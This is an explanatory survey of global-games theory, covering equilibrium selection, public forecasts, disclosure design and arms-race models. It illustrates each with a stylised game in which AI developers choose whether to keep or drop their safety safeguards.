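- Güth and Kalkofen's 1989 theory has each rival in effect toss its own coin. The probability is one sixteenth, and the threshold is about 0.94.

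For two players, all four theories give 1/2. Carlsson and van Damme defend their answer on the grounds that they derive a player's beliefs from its information, whereas the other theories assume a pattern of belief from the start. Their answer still relies on the errors being independent and equal in size, though later work shows that at least the equal size is not essential. In an example from Morris and Shin, two of three players have far more accurate signals than the third, and as all the errors shrink to zero, the threshold is the same as if the three were equally well informed.

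There is also good laboratory evidence that group size affects which outcome people reach in coordination games, according to *Group size as selection device* (2026).

Executives can reach the same choices without working through 70 rounds of elimination. Morris and Shin describe a procedure in which each executive estimates θ, supposes that every proportion of rivals keeping is equally likely, and does what is best on that supposition. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. A manager who has never heard of game theory might reason this way. The supposition may be wrong, since a developer with a signal of 0.9 should expect most of its rivals to keep, but it still leads to the right action.

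### When a dominance region is missing

The result changes if restraint is never dominant. Suppose the first company to build a very powerful system will take the whole market, so that no developer would keep its safeguards while a rival raced, however useful they were. In the example, this happens if θ can never exceed 0.9. The elimination from above then has no starting point, and it is an equilibrium for both developers to drop their safeguards at every signal. The elimination from below is unaffected, so both developers still drop their safeguards at θ = 0.4. But at θ = 0.7, where the full model guarantees mutual restraint, both outcomes are possible again.

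If instead a developer with a careful rival would always want to keep its own safeguards, perhaps because courts had made carelessness very expensive, θ would never be negative. The elimination from below could not start, and mutual restraint at θ = 0.4 would again be an equilibrium, though not the only one. So the prediction that both developers drop their safeguards depends on a situation in which safeguards are not worth keeping even with a careful rival. The developers must take that situation seriously, if only in their beliefs about each other's beliefs. An outsider who wanted to prevent mutual dropping could try to make the situation impossible, without changing the payoffs at θ = 0.4.

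Restraint must also become more attractive as more rivals show restraint. This is always true for two developers in a stag hunt, but it may not be for five, because a single racer among four careful companies might take most of the market, and racing is then most tempting when everyone else holds back. Morris and Shin warn that if the assumption fails near the threshold, some patterns of error leave no equilibrium in which all players use that threshold. A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. In Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner's model of bank runs, the incentive to withdraw does not always rise with the number of others withdrawing, yet there is still only one equilibrium if the errors are uniformly distributed.

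### Shared and separate doubts

The developers in the example are unsure about the same θ, which is essential because it lets A infer B's likely estimate from its own. In their stag hunt paper, Carlsson and van Damme also consider a different kind of doubt, which they find in Rousseau's original story. A hare happens to run past one hunter, who chases it, and this has no bearing on whether a hare runs past anyone else. If such events are independent and rare, hunting the stag can remain an equilibrium even when it is risky.

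Suppose five developers all know that θ is 0.4, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of a financial crisis that forces it to drop. The chance that a developer's four rivals all escape a crisis is about 81 percent, more than the 60 percent it needs to keep, so there is an equilibrium in which every developer that escapes keeps. Everyone dropping is also an equilibrium. These small independent doubts make restraint somewhat riskier but don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

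Carlsson and van Damme think that which kind of doubt to model depends on the context. AI developers seem to face both kinds. They are all uncertain about how dangerous the next generation of models will be and how severely governments will punish an accident. Uncertainty about a company's finances or its investors' patience is largely specific to that company. A global game applies to the shared kind of uncertainty, and an analyst who used it for the company-specific kind would predict a collapse of restraint that need not happen.

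### More than two actions

Real developers have more choices than keeping or dropping. They may test a model for two weeks or for two months. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a single outcome survives as the errors shrink, with any number of players and actions, if there are dominance regions at both ends and players want to do more when others do more. But which outcome survives can depend on the shape of the errors, such as how common large errors are compared with small ones, and they constructed an example with two identical players and four actions.

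A table by Christian Basteck, Tijmen Daniëls and Frank Heinemann (2013), which Oyama's notes reproduce, lists when the shape of the errors can affect the outcome. It never does with two players and two actions each, with any number of identical players and two actions, or with two identical players and three actions. It can with three players who have different payoffs and two actions each. Differences between players also matter in a model of currency crises that Morris and Shin describe, where the outcome depends on how accurate one large trader's information is relative to that of many small traders.

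For an industry with one dominant company, several smaller ones and a graded scale of safeguards, the theory therefore implies a single outcome but may not identify which one. To predict it, an observer would have to know the exact pattern of errors that the theory assumes are too small to notice.

### Other small doubts select other outcomes

In 2007, Weinstein and Yildiz raised a more basic objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, which considers small doubts that take other forms. They call an action rationalizable if it survives the kind of elimination used above. They proved that if every action is dominant for some possible payoffs, then any rationalizable action can become the only one left after a slight change in beliefs. For any k, the change can be small enough that beliefs stay almost the same at each of the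 first k levels of belief about beliefs.

One illustration is a version of the e-mail game that uses the developers' incentives at exactly θ = 0.4 and gives each message an even chance of being lost. If the alternative to 0.4 is θ = −0.4, where dropping is dominant, both players drop after any number of messages. If the alternative is θ = 1.2, where keeping is dominant, both keep. In this second version, if B has heard nothing, it assigns a probability of two thirds to θ being 1.2 and A keeping, so B keeps. If A knows θ is 0.4 but has had no reply, it assigns the same probability to B having heard nothing and keeping, so A keeps too. The reasoning continues through every later message. After 40 messages, the players in both versions have dozens of levels of knowledge that θ is 0.4. An investigator who could establish only those levels could not tell the two versions apart, though their outcomes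 are opposite.

Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable action. At θ = 0.4 under common knowledge, both actions are rationalizable, so an analyst who did not fully know the developers' beliefs could not predict which action they would choose. Penta later generalised the theorem to cases where some actions could not be dominant.

Dropping spreads even if the bad state is very unlikely at the outset. In the e-mail game with reliable messages, a 1 percent chance was enough. Keeping spreads only under stricter conditions. At θ = 0.4, a developer that gets no reply must be at least 60 percent sure that its own message was the one that failed, which requires at least a third of all messages to go missing. The better state must also have an initial probability of at least one in seven. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge the general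 point. When the true payoffs are very likely beforehand, as in the cases Kajii and Morris had studied, small doubts can select only the risk-dominant outcome in this example. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no such earlier stage, and that the initial lottery over θ is a device theorists use to describe the beliefs people already have.

Not all games are as sensitive as this one. Another paper by Weinstein and Yildiz, *Impact of higher-order uncertainty*, gives a condition under which the effect of beliefs beyond level k shrinks exponentially as k grows. Roughly, each player must respond to a change in the others' expected behaviour with a smaller change of its own. Developers that adjusted their safety budgets gradually in response to each other might meet this condition. Two developers in a stag hunt do not, because a small change in confidence can switch either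 of them from one action to the other.

### Beliefs about rank

The main reply came from defenders of global games and, eventually, from one of the critics. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) granted that the theory replaces common knowledge of the payoffs with common knowledge of how the errors arise, which is hardly more realistic. But they argued that the noisy measurements are only a convenient way to present the theory. The result depends on a player's beliefs about its rank, meaning how likely it thinks others are to have more favourable evidence than its own. If these beliefs stay the same from one signal to the next, one outcome remains, even if nobody measures anything with an error.

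They explain this with a student who gets a high mark and cares only about coming near the top of the class. The mark is good news if it shows that the student did well, and bad news if it shows that the test was easy and that others probably did even better. In the basic global game, a high mark is neither good nor bad news, because players consider themselves typical whatever mark they get.

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, turned this into a general theorem. A single rationalizable action remains whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, and they argue that this condition drives the selection results in the global games literature. The theorem identifies the beliefs that lead to the global-game outcome but leaves open whether people have them, so it does not refute the 2007 critique, which Yildiz co-wrote.

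Rank beliefs also make the threshold easy to recalculate. In the kind of game the developers play, a player at the threshold has an estimate of θ equal to the probability it gives to its rival's signal being lower (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2024). A developer that considers itself typical puts this probability at one half, so the threshold is 0.5. If each developer, when undecided, instead thought its rival was 70 percent likely to be less inclined to restraint, the threshold would rise to 0.7. If each thought this only 30 percent likely, the threshold would fall to 0.3, and both would choose restraint at θ = 0.4.

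This also explains the two e-mail examples. When the alternative is θ = −0.4, each player thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is closer to the bad state than the player itself is, while in the other version it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is closer to the good state. The corresponding thresholds are two thirds and one third, and 0.4 lies between them.

The two developers' beliefs about rank may contradict each other. Each may believe that it is the more responsible of the two, and Morris and Shin note that their approach can accommodate players who start with different views of the world. Two companies could then both drop their safeguards at θ = 0.6, where they would keep them in the standard model, because each has a low opinion of the other. Correcting those opinions would restore restraint without changing the costs or the danger.

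Anand and König (2026) draw a similar lesson for finance in *Multiple equilibria?*, a Bundesbank discussion paper. They argue that fragility comes from how information and beliefs are structured as well as from weak fundamentals, and that global games can help judge when measures such as disclosure rules will increase stability. Disclosure gives everyone the same evidence, which changes each player's beliefs about whether its own estimate is higher or lower than others'. If a published forecast of θ is worse than a developer's own estimate, the developer will expect its rival's estimate to be somewhat worse than its own.

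## 1998 to 2007: how public information moves the outcome

In the 1993 model, the developers have only private evidence about θ. Real companies also read the same reports and forecasts, and each knows that its rivals read them. Economists worked out the effects of shared evidence mainly in research on currencies and central banks.

That research began with a model that had no public signal. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) describes a government that fixes its exchange rate and speculators who decide whether to pay the cost of betting against it. If the economy is very weak, the government gives up even if nobody attacks. If it is very strong, the currency would fall too little to cover the cost of an attack. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", meaning that an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join. By most accounts,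 several European currencies had been in this state for at least two years before their crises in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own, so weakness alone does not explain when the attacks came.

When speculators receive slightly inaccurate private signals, the model has a single critical level of economic strength, below which they always attack. That level depends on things that policy can change, such as the cost of speculating. Morris and Shin concluded that the amount of information matters less than how public it is. Speculators who all know that the economy is sound may still attack if they are unsure what the others know.

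### A public forecast of θ

Suppose an outside institute publishes a forecast of θ, which both developers read. In their later survey of global games, Morris and Shin solve the investment game with such a public signal. Their solution applies here because the developers have the same incentives as the investors, but the institute and the numbers below are only illustrative.

The forecast y has precision α, and each developer's private signal x has precision β. The errors now follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and a standard error of 0.1 corresponds to a precision of 100. A developer's best estimate of θ, written ξ (xi), weights the two pieces of evidence by their precision:

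ξ = (αy + βx) / (α + β).

Each developer keeps its safeguards if its estimate is above some threshold ξ*. As before, a developer at the threshold is indifferent, so ξ* equals the probability that the rival drops. The rival combines the same y with its own private signal, and its estimate exceeds ξ* only if that signal is above

ξ* + (α/β)(ξ* − y).

The developer at the threshold expects the rival's private signal to be ξ* on average, with a variance of 1/(α + β) + 1/β. The first term is the developer's own uncertainty about θ and the second is the rival's error. Dividing the rival's shortfall, (α/β)(ξ* − y), by the square root of this variance gives the threshold equation

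ξ* = Φ(√γ (ξ* − y)), with γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The parameter γ (gamma) rises with the precision of the forecast and falls with the precision of the private signals. When γ is close to zero, the threshold is close to one half, as in the 1993 model. The table gives the solutions when the private signals have a standard error of 0.1.

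| Standard error of the forecast | γ | Threshold if y = 0.4 | Threshold if y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A vague public forecast has little effect on what the developers do. A forecast with an error of 0.2 largely determines their choices, even though it is only half as accurate as a private signal. If that forecast is 0.4, a developer needs a private signal above 0.81 to keep its safeguards. If the forecast is 0.6, a private signal above 0.19 is enough.

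If θ is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.4, the forecast is too low by one standard error. Without it, both developers would have kept their safeguards about 71 percent of the time. With it, each has less than a 2 percent chance of seeing a private signal high enough for it to keep them. If θ is instead 0.4 and the forecast is 0.6, both developers keep their safeguards 97 percent of the time. In this game, an optimistic error can leave both developers better off than an accurate forecast would have.

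### Why public news counts for more than its content

A developer that reads a forecast learns about θ and also learns what its rival has read. If the forecast is 0.4 with an error of 0.2, and a developer's overall estimate is 0.5, its private signal must have been 0.525. The developer suspects this signal was a little too favourable, so it expects its rival's signal to be about 0.5 and its rival's estimate to be about 0.48. It therefore puts the chance that the rival's estimate is below 0.5 at 57 percent. If rivals below 0.5 drop, a developer at 0.5 drops too. That makes a developer at 0.55 more doubtful, and the process continues until the threshold reaches 0.73.

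The forecast makes up a fifth of each developer's estimate, so a fall in the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the estimate by 0.04. A private signal 0.05 higher would restore the estimate. But a developer at the threshold needs a signal 0.63 higher, more than twelve times as much, to remain willing to keep its safeguards.

Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier. It is largest when private and public evidence agree, reaching about 15 in this example. They use it to explain why markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that only repeat what everyone knows, and why briefing hundreds of investors on one conference call moves markets more than giving each the same briefing in turn. They also suggest it may help explain why cities subsidise football stadiums in run-down areas, since each firm that sees such a conspicuous investment knows that other firms have seen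 it too.

A forecast can decide the outcome even when the developers give it almost no weight as evidence. If the forecast has an error of 0.05 and the private signals have an error of 0.008, the forecast makes up 2.5 percent of each developer's estimate. Yet the threshold is 0.76 if the forecast is 0.45, and 0.24 if it is 0.55. When θ is close to one half, each developer knows θ almost exactly from its own evidence but still acts on the forecast, because it expects its rival to be slightly swayed by the forecast and to expect the same of others.

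### When several outcomes become possible again

The threshold equation can have more than one solution. Its right-hand side rises with ξ* at a rate of at most √(γ/2π). If this rate never exceeds 1, the two sides can meet only once. So there is a single outcome for every possible forecast if and only if γ is at most 2π, or about 6.28. With private errors of 0.1, this condition holds only if the forecast's error is at least about 0.17.

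At an error of 0.15, γ is 11.7, and there are three thresholds for any forecast between about 0.45 and 0.55. For a forecast of 0.5, the thresholds are 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93, and the middle one is unstable. If θ is also near 0.5, almost every estimate a developer could form falls well between the lowest and highest thresholds, so both developers keep if they expect the low threshold and drop if they expect the high one. The theory does not determine which of the two applies.

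A forecast of 0.4 with an error of 0.15 still leaves only one threshold, 0.98, so the developers drop. An equilibrium with mutual restraint reappears at that forecast only when the error is below about 0.14. So for two developers at θ = 0.4, more accurate public evidence first makes dropping more certain and later makes restraint possible again, but never guarantees it.

Better private evidence has the opposite effect. If the forecast's error stays at 0.15 and the private errors fall below about 0.076, a single outcome remains whatever the forecast. Hellwig's *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (2002) examines what happens when both kinds of evidence improve together. The several outcomes of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the square root of the private variance. For example,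 if the private variance falls to a hundredth of its former value, the public variance must fall to less than a tenth. An earlier version, *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium in Co-ordination*, concluded that Morris and Shin's 1998 result is not robust in this sense once players have some valuable public information.

All these calculations let the accuracy of public information vary separately from that of private information. Angeletos and Werning (2004) argue in *Crises and Prices* that the two are usually linked in a crisis, because much public information comes from what people do. In the run-up to Argentina's crisis of 2001 and 2002, for instance, depositors and investors closely watched bank deposit figures and the forward price of the peso, which reflected the decisions of other depositors and investors. When individuals have more accurate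 private information, they act on it more strongly, so prices and published totals also reflect the fundamentals more accurately.

In one version of their model, people see a noisy public measure of how many others are attacking, and the error in what they can learn from it is proportional to the error in their private signals. To apply the same rule to the developers' game, suppose the public signal comes from a published index of industry conduct, whose error is always twice the private error. With private errors of 0.1, the public error is 0.2, γ is 3.5, and there is a single outcome. If every developer's evidence becomes twice as accurate, the public error falls to 0.1 and γ rises to 13.9, so several outcomes are possible for some forecasts. If the public error had stayed at 0.2, γ would have fallen to 0.8.

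The effect can be even stronger when the public signal is the price of a financial asset. In Angeletos and Werning's main version, halving the private error divides the public error by four. Very accurate private evidence therefore guarantees that several outcomes are possible, which reverses the result of the 1993 model. However, if traders pay little attention to risk, prices respond less to better information, and in one such case very accurate private signals leave a single outcome. A purely simultaneous index of people's actions is somewhat artificial, because people would have to act on a total that includes their own. But the result survives if some people move early, the rest see a noisy measure of what the early movers did, and enough people are in the second group.

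Better information can also make a single outcome less stable. Angeletos and Werning find that with less noise, the outcome depends more on the random shocks that remain in the public signal. Morris and Shin later acknowledged the general criticism in their work on common belief, noting that the conditions for a single outcome fail when prices convey information and private signals are accurate enough.

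Policy is another source of public information. A government that acts to prevent a crisis may reveal that it expects one, and Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan studied this kind of signalling in a global game in 2006. Suppose the developers share a forecast of 0.5 with an error of 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.5. A fine of 0.25 for dropping safeguards while the rival keeps them would, on its own, lower the threshold to slightly below zero. But if the developers conclude that the regulator would impose such a fine only if it knew that safeguards were a bad bargain, their forecast might fall to 0.3. The threshold would then rise to about 0.75, and the fine would have made restraint less likely.

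### Can more public information do harm?

The best-known dispute about public information concerns a different kind of game, in which people choose a point on a scale. In the model in *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), each of many people wants to choose a number close to θ and also close to the numbers that others choose. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1. One person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when people choose numbers close to θ. In AI, the number might be how strict a company makes its safeguards, and θ how strict the danger requires them to be.

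Each person's choice is a weighted average of the public signal y and the private signal x:

(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

The factor 1 − r reduces the weight on private evidence. Everyone has seen y, while other people's private signals are hard to guess, so y is more useful for predicting what others will do. People therefore give the public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies, and any error in it shifts everyone's actions in the same direction.

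Suppose r is 0.75, the private errors are 0.1 and the public error is 0.4. Accuracy alone would justify a weight of 6 percent on the public signal, but people give it 20 percent. The average squared distance between their choices and θ is then 0.0128, compared with 0.0100 if the public signal did not exist. If the public signal were as accurate as the private ones, the figure would be 0.0068. More accurate private evidence always helps in this model. A small improvement in public evidence does harm if and only if

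α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

Morris and Shin advised official bodies not to publish more information to well-informed markets unless they could make it very accurate. They also warned that people who rely more on public signals have less reason to gather their own evidence, an effect the model's formulas leave out. By the same logic, an AI company that expected its rivals to follow a published risk index might spend less on its own testing.

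Newspapers and economists took the result as an argument against openness, but Lars Svensson objected in *Social Value of Public Information* (2005). The right-hand side of the condition above is at most 1/8, when r is 3/4, so more public information can do harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of an individual's private information. Svensson considers this extremely unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data and analysis than any single firm, and he cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. If public and private signals are equally accurate, society is always better off with the public signal than without it.

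Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but argued that whether public information helps depends on the setting. A public signal is better than silence only if it is at least 2r − 1 times as precise as private signals. This threshold can be high when people care mostly about matching each other. With r at 0.95, the public signal must be at least 90 percent as precise. Public signals about AI may be less likely to meet the threshold than those from central banks, since a company usually knows more about its own systems than an outside body does.

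They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent. If the conventional wisdom is mistaken, an official estimate may contain the same mistake. In their example, a central bank can publish its best estimate, which shares an error with private beliefs, or a cruder one that does not. At one setting, the best estimate has half the error variance of the cruder one, but the average squared distance between people's choices and θ is about 12 percent larger. Svensson answered that publishing the best estimate is better under a setting he considers more sensible. In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) let the central bank act on the economy as well as publish information, which considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original conclusions.

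The effect of public information on welfare depends largely on whether coordination benefits society. In the 2002 model, it does not. Svensson cites models by Angeletos and Pavan and by Hellwig, each with different economic assumptions, in which more public information raises welfare. The two AI developers both gain when both keep their safeguards, so the 2002 result does not apply to them directly. The danger for them is that a discouraging public forecast can lead both to drop safeguards that would have been worth keeping together.

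### Designing disclosure

If public news has such a large effect, a regulator might choose carefully what to publish. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) studies games similar to the developers', with two players, two actions and equal payoffs. It assumes that players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, and looks for the public information that makes them most likely to reach the equilibrium that is better for both. Suppose the developers have no private evidence and think θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7. If the regulator publishes nothing, their expected value of θ is 0.55 and they keep their safeguards. If the regulator reveals θ, they drop their safeguards when θ is 0.4.

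The problem is harder when people have private evidence. In *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, Inostroza and Pavan (2025) consider a regulator that publishes the results of bank stress tests, which measure whether banks could survive a crisis. Investors also have their own evidence, and the regulator assumes they will panic whenever its announcement could lead to either calm or panic. Inostroza and Pavan find that optimal tests lead all investors to take the same action but "should not generate consensus among market participants" about the banks' soundness.

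A version of Inostroza and Pavan's idea applies to the developers under the assumptions of the 1993 model, with private signals within 0.1 of θ, though Inostroza and Pavan do not discuss AI. Suppose a regulator knows θ and runs a pass-fail test, publishing only whether θ is above 0.41. After a pass, both developers keep their safeguards, whatever their private signals. Without the test, each would keep them only if its signal were above 0.5.

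For example, before the result, a developer with a private signal of 0.4 thinks its rival's signal is as likely to be lower as higher. After a pass, it knows that θ is between 0.41 and 0.5, and the chance that its rival has a lower signal falls to 22.5 percent. Even if its rival would drop at any lower signal, the developer would expect to gain 0.455 − 0.225 = 0.23 by keeping. The same calculation favours keeping at every signal that is possible after a pass. Elimination from above, which stopped at 0.5 without the result, therefore continues down to the lowest possible signal.

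The regulator cannot make the pass mark much lower. With a mark below 0.4, a developer with a signal of 0.5 would already know that θ had passed, so the old threshold of 0.5 would remain an equilibrium. The test is more powerful when private beliefs vary more. If the private errors were as large as 0.15, for example, the mark could be almost as low as 0.35, and developers at θ = 0.4 would pass and keep their safeguards. If the regulator instead published the exact value of θ, it would be common knowledge among the developers, and both outcomes would again be possible for any value between 0 and 1.

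A pass/fail test is the best policy if an investor with a higher private signal is always more optimistic than one with a lower signal, whatever the regulator announces. When announcements can change who is more optimistic, more detail may help. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, no pass/fail test can prevent every avoidable default, but the regulator can prevent them all by also announcing whether a bank that passed is in a middle range or at one of the extremes. Sometimes the best policy fails some strong banks and passes weaker ones, because this makes it harder for investors to reach a common view of the fundamentals.

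These results assume that the regulator commits to its rule in advance. A regulator that wanted restraint would be tempted to announce a pass at θ = 0.3 as well, and if the developers expected that, a pass would no longer reassure them. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) describes a policy that avoids this problem in games that unfold over time. The designer stays silent while players choose the action it prefers, and releases inconclusive public information only if they begin to switch away from that action. The designer never has a reason to abandon this policy, and the policy makes the designer's preferred outcome the only equilibrium.

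### When developers share their evidence

Developers might also show each other their test results. If they did this perfectly and knew they had, their shared estimate would be common knowledge, and both outcomes would again be possible at 0.4.

Information sharing is usually imperfect. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015), Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues study players who each have a private signal and also receive slightly garbled copies of everyone else's signals. The paper proves that no equilibrium exists in which each player decides just by comparing its best estimate of the fundamental with a threshold.

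In the developers' game, a developer's estimate of θ is no longer enough to determine its choice. Suppose the private signals have an error of 0.1 and the messages between the developers add a further error of 0.1. A developer then gives its own signal twice the weight of the message. If both are 0.5, it estimates θ at 0.5 and expects its rival's estimate to be 0.5 as well. If its own signal is 0.4 and the message is 0.7, it still estimates θ at 0.5, but it expects its rival's estimate to be about 0.53, because the message is based on the rival's own signal, which the rival weights more heavily. The developer therefore has more reason to keep its safeguards in the second case, although its own estimate of θ is the same in both.

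Mahdavifar and colleagues show that a more complicated rule, which treats a player's own signal and the messages separately, does give an equilibrium if the evidence is noisy enough. They conjecture that no such symmetric equilibrium exists at some lower noise levels.

Players may also choose what evidence to collect. Hellwig and Veldkamp, in *Knowing What Others Know*, find that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. Differences in belief are then hard to sustain, and there may again be several equilibria. Two developers that began with separate tests might therefore both start relying on the same outside forecast, even if each could learn more about θ from its own tests.

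## 2004 to 2010: mutual fear in models of arms races and deterrence

So far the developers have mostly been uncertain about θ, which is the same for both. A developer may also doubt its rival's motives, since the rival's leaders might care little about safety and drop their safeguards whatever anyone else did. States have long had such doubts about each other, and economists' models of these doubts are the closest precedents for rivals who would disarm together if each could count on the other.

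Thomas Schelling illustrated mutual fear in 1960 with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who analysed it as a stag hunt in 1978, thought that states fall into arms races partly because they do not understand the spiral they are in. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that governments can fall into arms races even when they understand the spiral perfectly.

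### How a small chance of an aggressive rival spreads

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs c. A government that builds alone gains µ (mu) from its lead, and one that does not build while its rival does loses d. The table gives the payoffs of the government that chooses the row.

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | µ − c |
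| Do not build | −d | 0 |

Each government knows its own c but not its rival's, and the two costs are independent draws from the same distribution. Every possible cost is below d, so any government would build against a rival that builds. A government with a cost below µ would build whatever its rival did. The others would rather that neither side built.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, µ is 0.05 and d is 1.05. The incentives are then the same as in the developers' game, with c − µ in place of θ. Baliga and Sjöström did not write about AI. Applied to AI developers, their model gives each company its own θ, which only that company knows and which is equally likely to be anything from −0.05 to 0.95.

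A developer with a negative θ drops its safeguards whatever its rival does, and a given rival has a 5 percent chance of being such a developer. A developer with θ = 0.03 would keep its safeguards if it were sure its rival would too, but it expects to gain at most 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02 by keeping them, so it drops them. So does every other developer with θ below 0.05. Together with the first group, these developers make up 10 percent of possible rivals, so everyone with θ below 0.10 drops their safeguards as well. Each further round of this reasoning raises the cutoff by 0.05. After 20 rounds every developer drops its safeguards, even one with θ = 0.9, which would have kept them given a 10 percent chance that its rival did.

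The chance of a truly aggressive rival can be much smaller. If µ is 0.001 and d is still 1.05, only one government in a thousand is bound to build, but all governments build after 82 rounds.

Whether the fear reaches everyone depends on how the costs are distributed. Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is at most c. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

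The condition ensures that a government, whatever its cost of building, would build if it expected every government with a lower cost to build. When the condition holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small µ is. When the condition fails for some cost level and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments stay unarmed.

A small chance that a rival is unconditionally peaceful can stop the spread. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) solves a version in which costs are evenly distributed and some are so high that a government would not build even against an armed rival. For the developers, this corresponds to raising the top of θ's range from 0.95 to 1.2 while the bottom stays at −0.05. There is then a 16 percent chance that a rival would keep its safeguards whatever the other developer did. The spread stops at θ = 0.2, and each developer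 drops its safeguards with a probability of 20 percent instead of with certainty.

The spread also requires doubt on both sides. Suppose everyone knows B's θ is 0.4, while A's remains private. B thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that A is bound to drop, so in one equilibrium B keeps, and A keeps unless its θ is negative. Mutual dropping is also an equilibrium. Good evidence about one company's motives might therefore be enough to make restraint possible, even if its rival's motives remained private.

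The governments can also talk before they choose whether to arm. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, yet Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which moderately tough governments admit to being hawks, because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. The toughest and the mildest governments both present themselves as doves. The admissions identify the governments through which fear would otherwise have spread to the mild ones. If governments that are certain to arm are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

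In the 2011 version, an outside extremist who knows government A's cost of building, and always wants A to build, can make a provocative public statement. Both governments then become more likely to build, since each expects the other to react. The extremist's silence is also alarming, because it suggests that A may build without encouragement.

### Attacking for gain and attacking out of fear

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments build weapons either because they want the lead or because they fear being left behind. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, measure these two motives separately in a global game between two armed groups. In every period, each group either stays peaceful or attacks. If both stay peaceful, each receives π for that period and the game continues. An attack ends the peace, and each group then gets F in total if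 it attacked first, W if both attacked at once, or S if it was attacked while peaceful, where F > W > S.

Permanent peace is worth π/(1 − δ), where the discount factor δ measures how much the groups value the future. The predatory incentive, F − π/(1 − δ), is the gain from attacking a group that would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is the gain from attacking a group that is going to attack anyway.

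If both groups know π exactly, peace is possible whenever the predatory incentive is zero or less. The size of the preemptive incentive does not matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium each group is certain that the other will not attack and so disregards the loss it would suffer from a surprise attack.

Now let π vary slightly from period to period, and let each group estimate it with a small private error. As in the 1993 model, a group at its threshold thinks the other equally likely to attack or not, so the two incentives count equally. For groups of equal strength, peace lasts only if

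(F − π/(1 − δ)) + (W − S) < 0.

This remains true as the errors shrink towards zero, so the possibility of a surprise attack still determines whether there is peace, even though such attacks on a peaceful group almost never happen.

The developers' threshold splits in the same way. A developer that drops safeguards gains −θ if its rival is careful and 1 − θ if its rival is careless. At θ = 0.4, the first gain is −0.4, so neither developer is tempted to exploit a careful rival. The second is 0.6, which makes the sum positive, so both drop their safeguards, and they do so only out of fear that the other will.

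### Guns, nuclear weapons and unequal strength

Chassang and Padro i Miquel wanted to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the peace between the superpowers, while semi-automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. In the table, which uses invented numbers, peace is worth 10 and both groups always have the same weapons.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Predatory incentive | Preemptive incentive | Sum |
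|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Rifles | 7 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Nuclear | −48 | −49 | −50 | −58 | 1 | −57 |

If the groups know π exactly, peace is possible in all three rows, and more weapons always make it easier to sustain because they reduce the payoff from attacking first. If each group has slight private doubt about π, rifles lead to war. Rifles make a surprise attack less profitable, but they hurt the victim much more than the attacker, so each group becomes more anxious to avoid being the victim. Nuclear weapons restore peace because they ruin everyone regardless of who attacked first.

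For groups of unequal strength, Harsanyi and Selten's test multiplies the two groups' losses from breaking the peace (10 − F for each) and compares the result with the product of their losses from being caught unprepared (W − S for each). Peace prevails if the first product is larger. With rifles on both sides, the products are 3 × 3 = 9 and 4 × 4 = 16, which means war. If one group arms itself so heavily that its F, W and S become 9, 8.5 and 8, while the weaker group's fall to −1, −2 and −3, the products become 1 × 11 = 11 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This means peace, because the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker group has little to gain from striking first. But the stronger group would attack if it could get more than 10 by doing so, so the weaker one must keep enough weapons to prevent that. When π is known exactly, inequality only does harm, because it increases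 the stronger group's temptation to attack.

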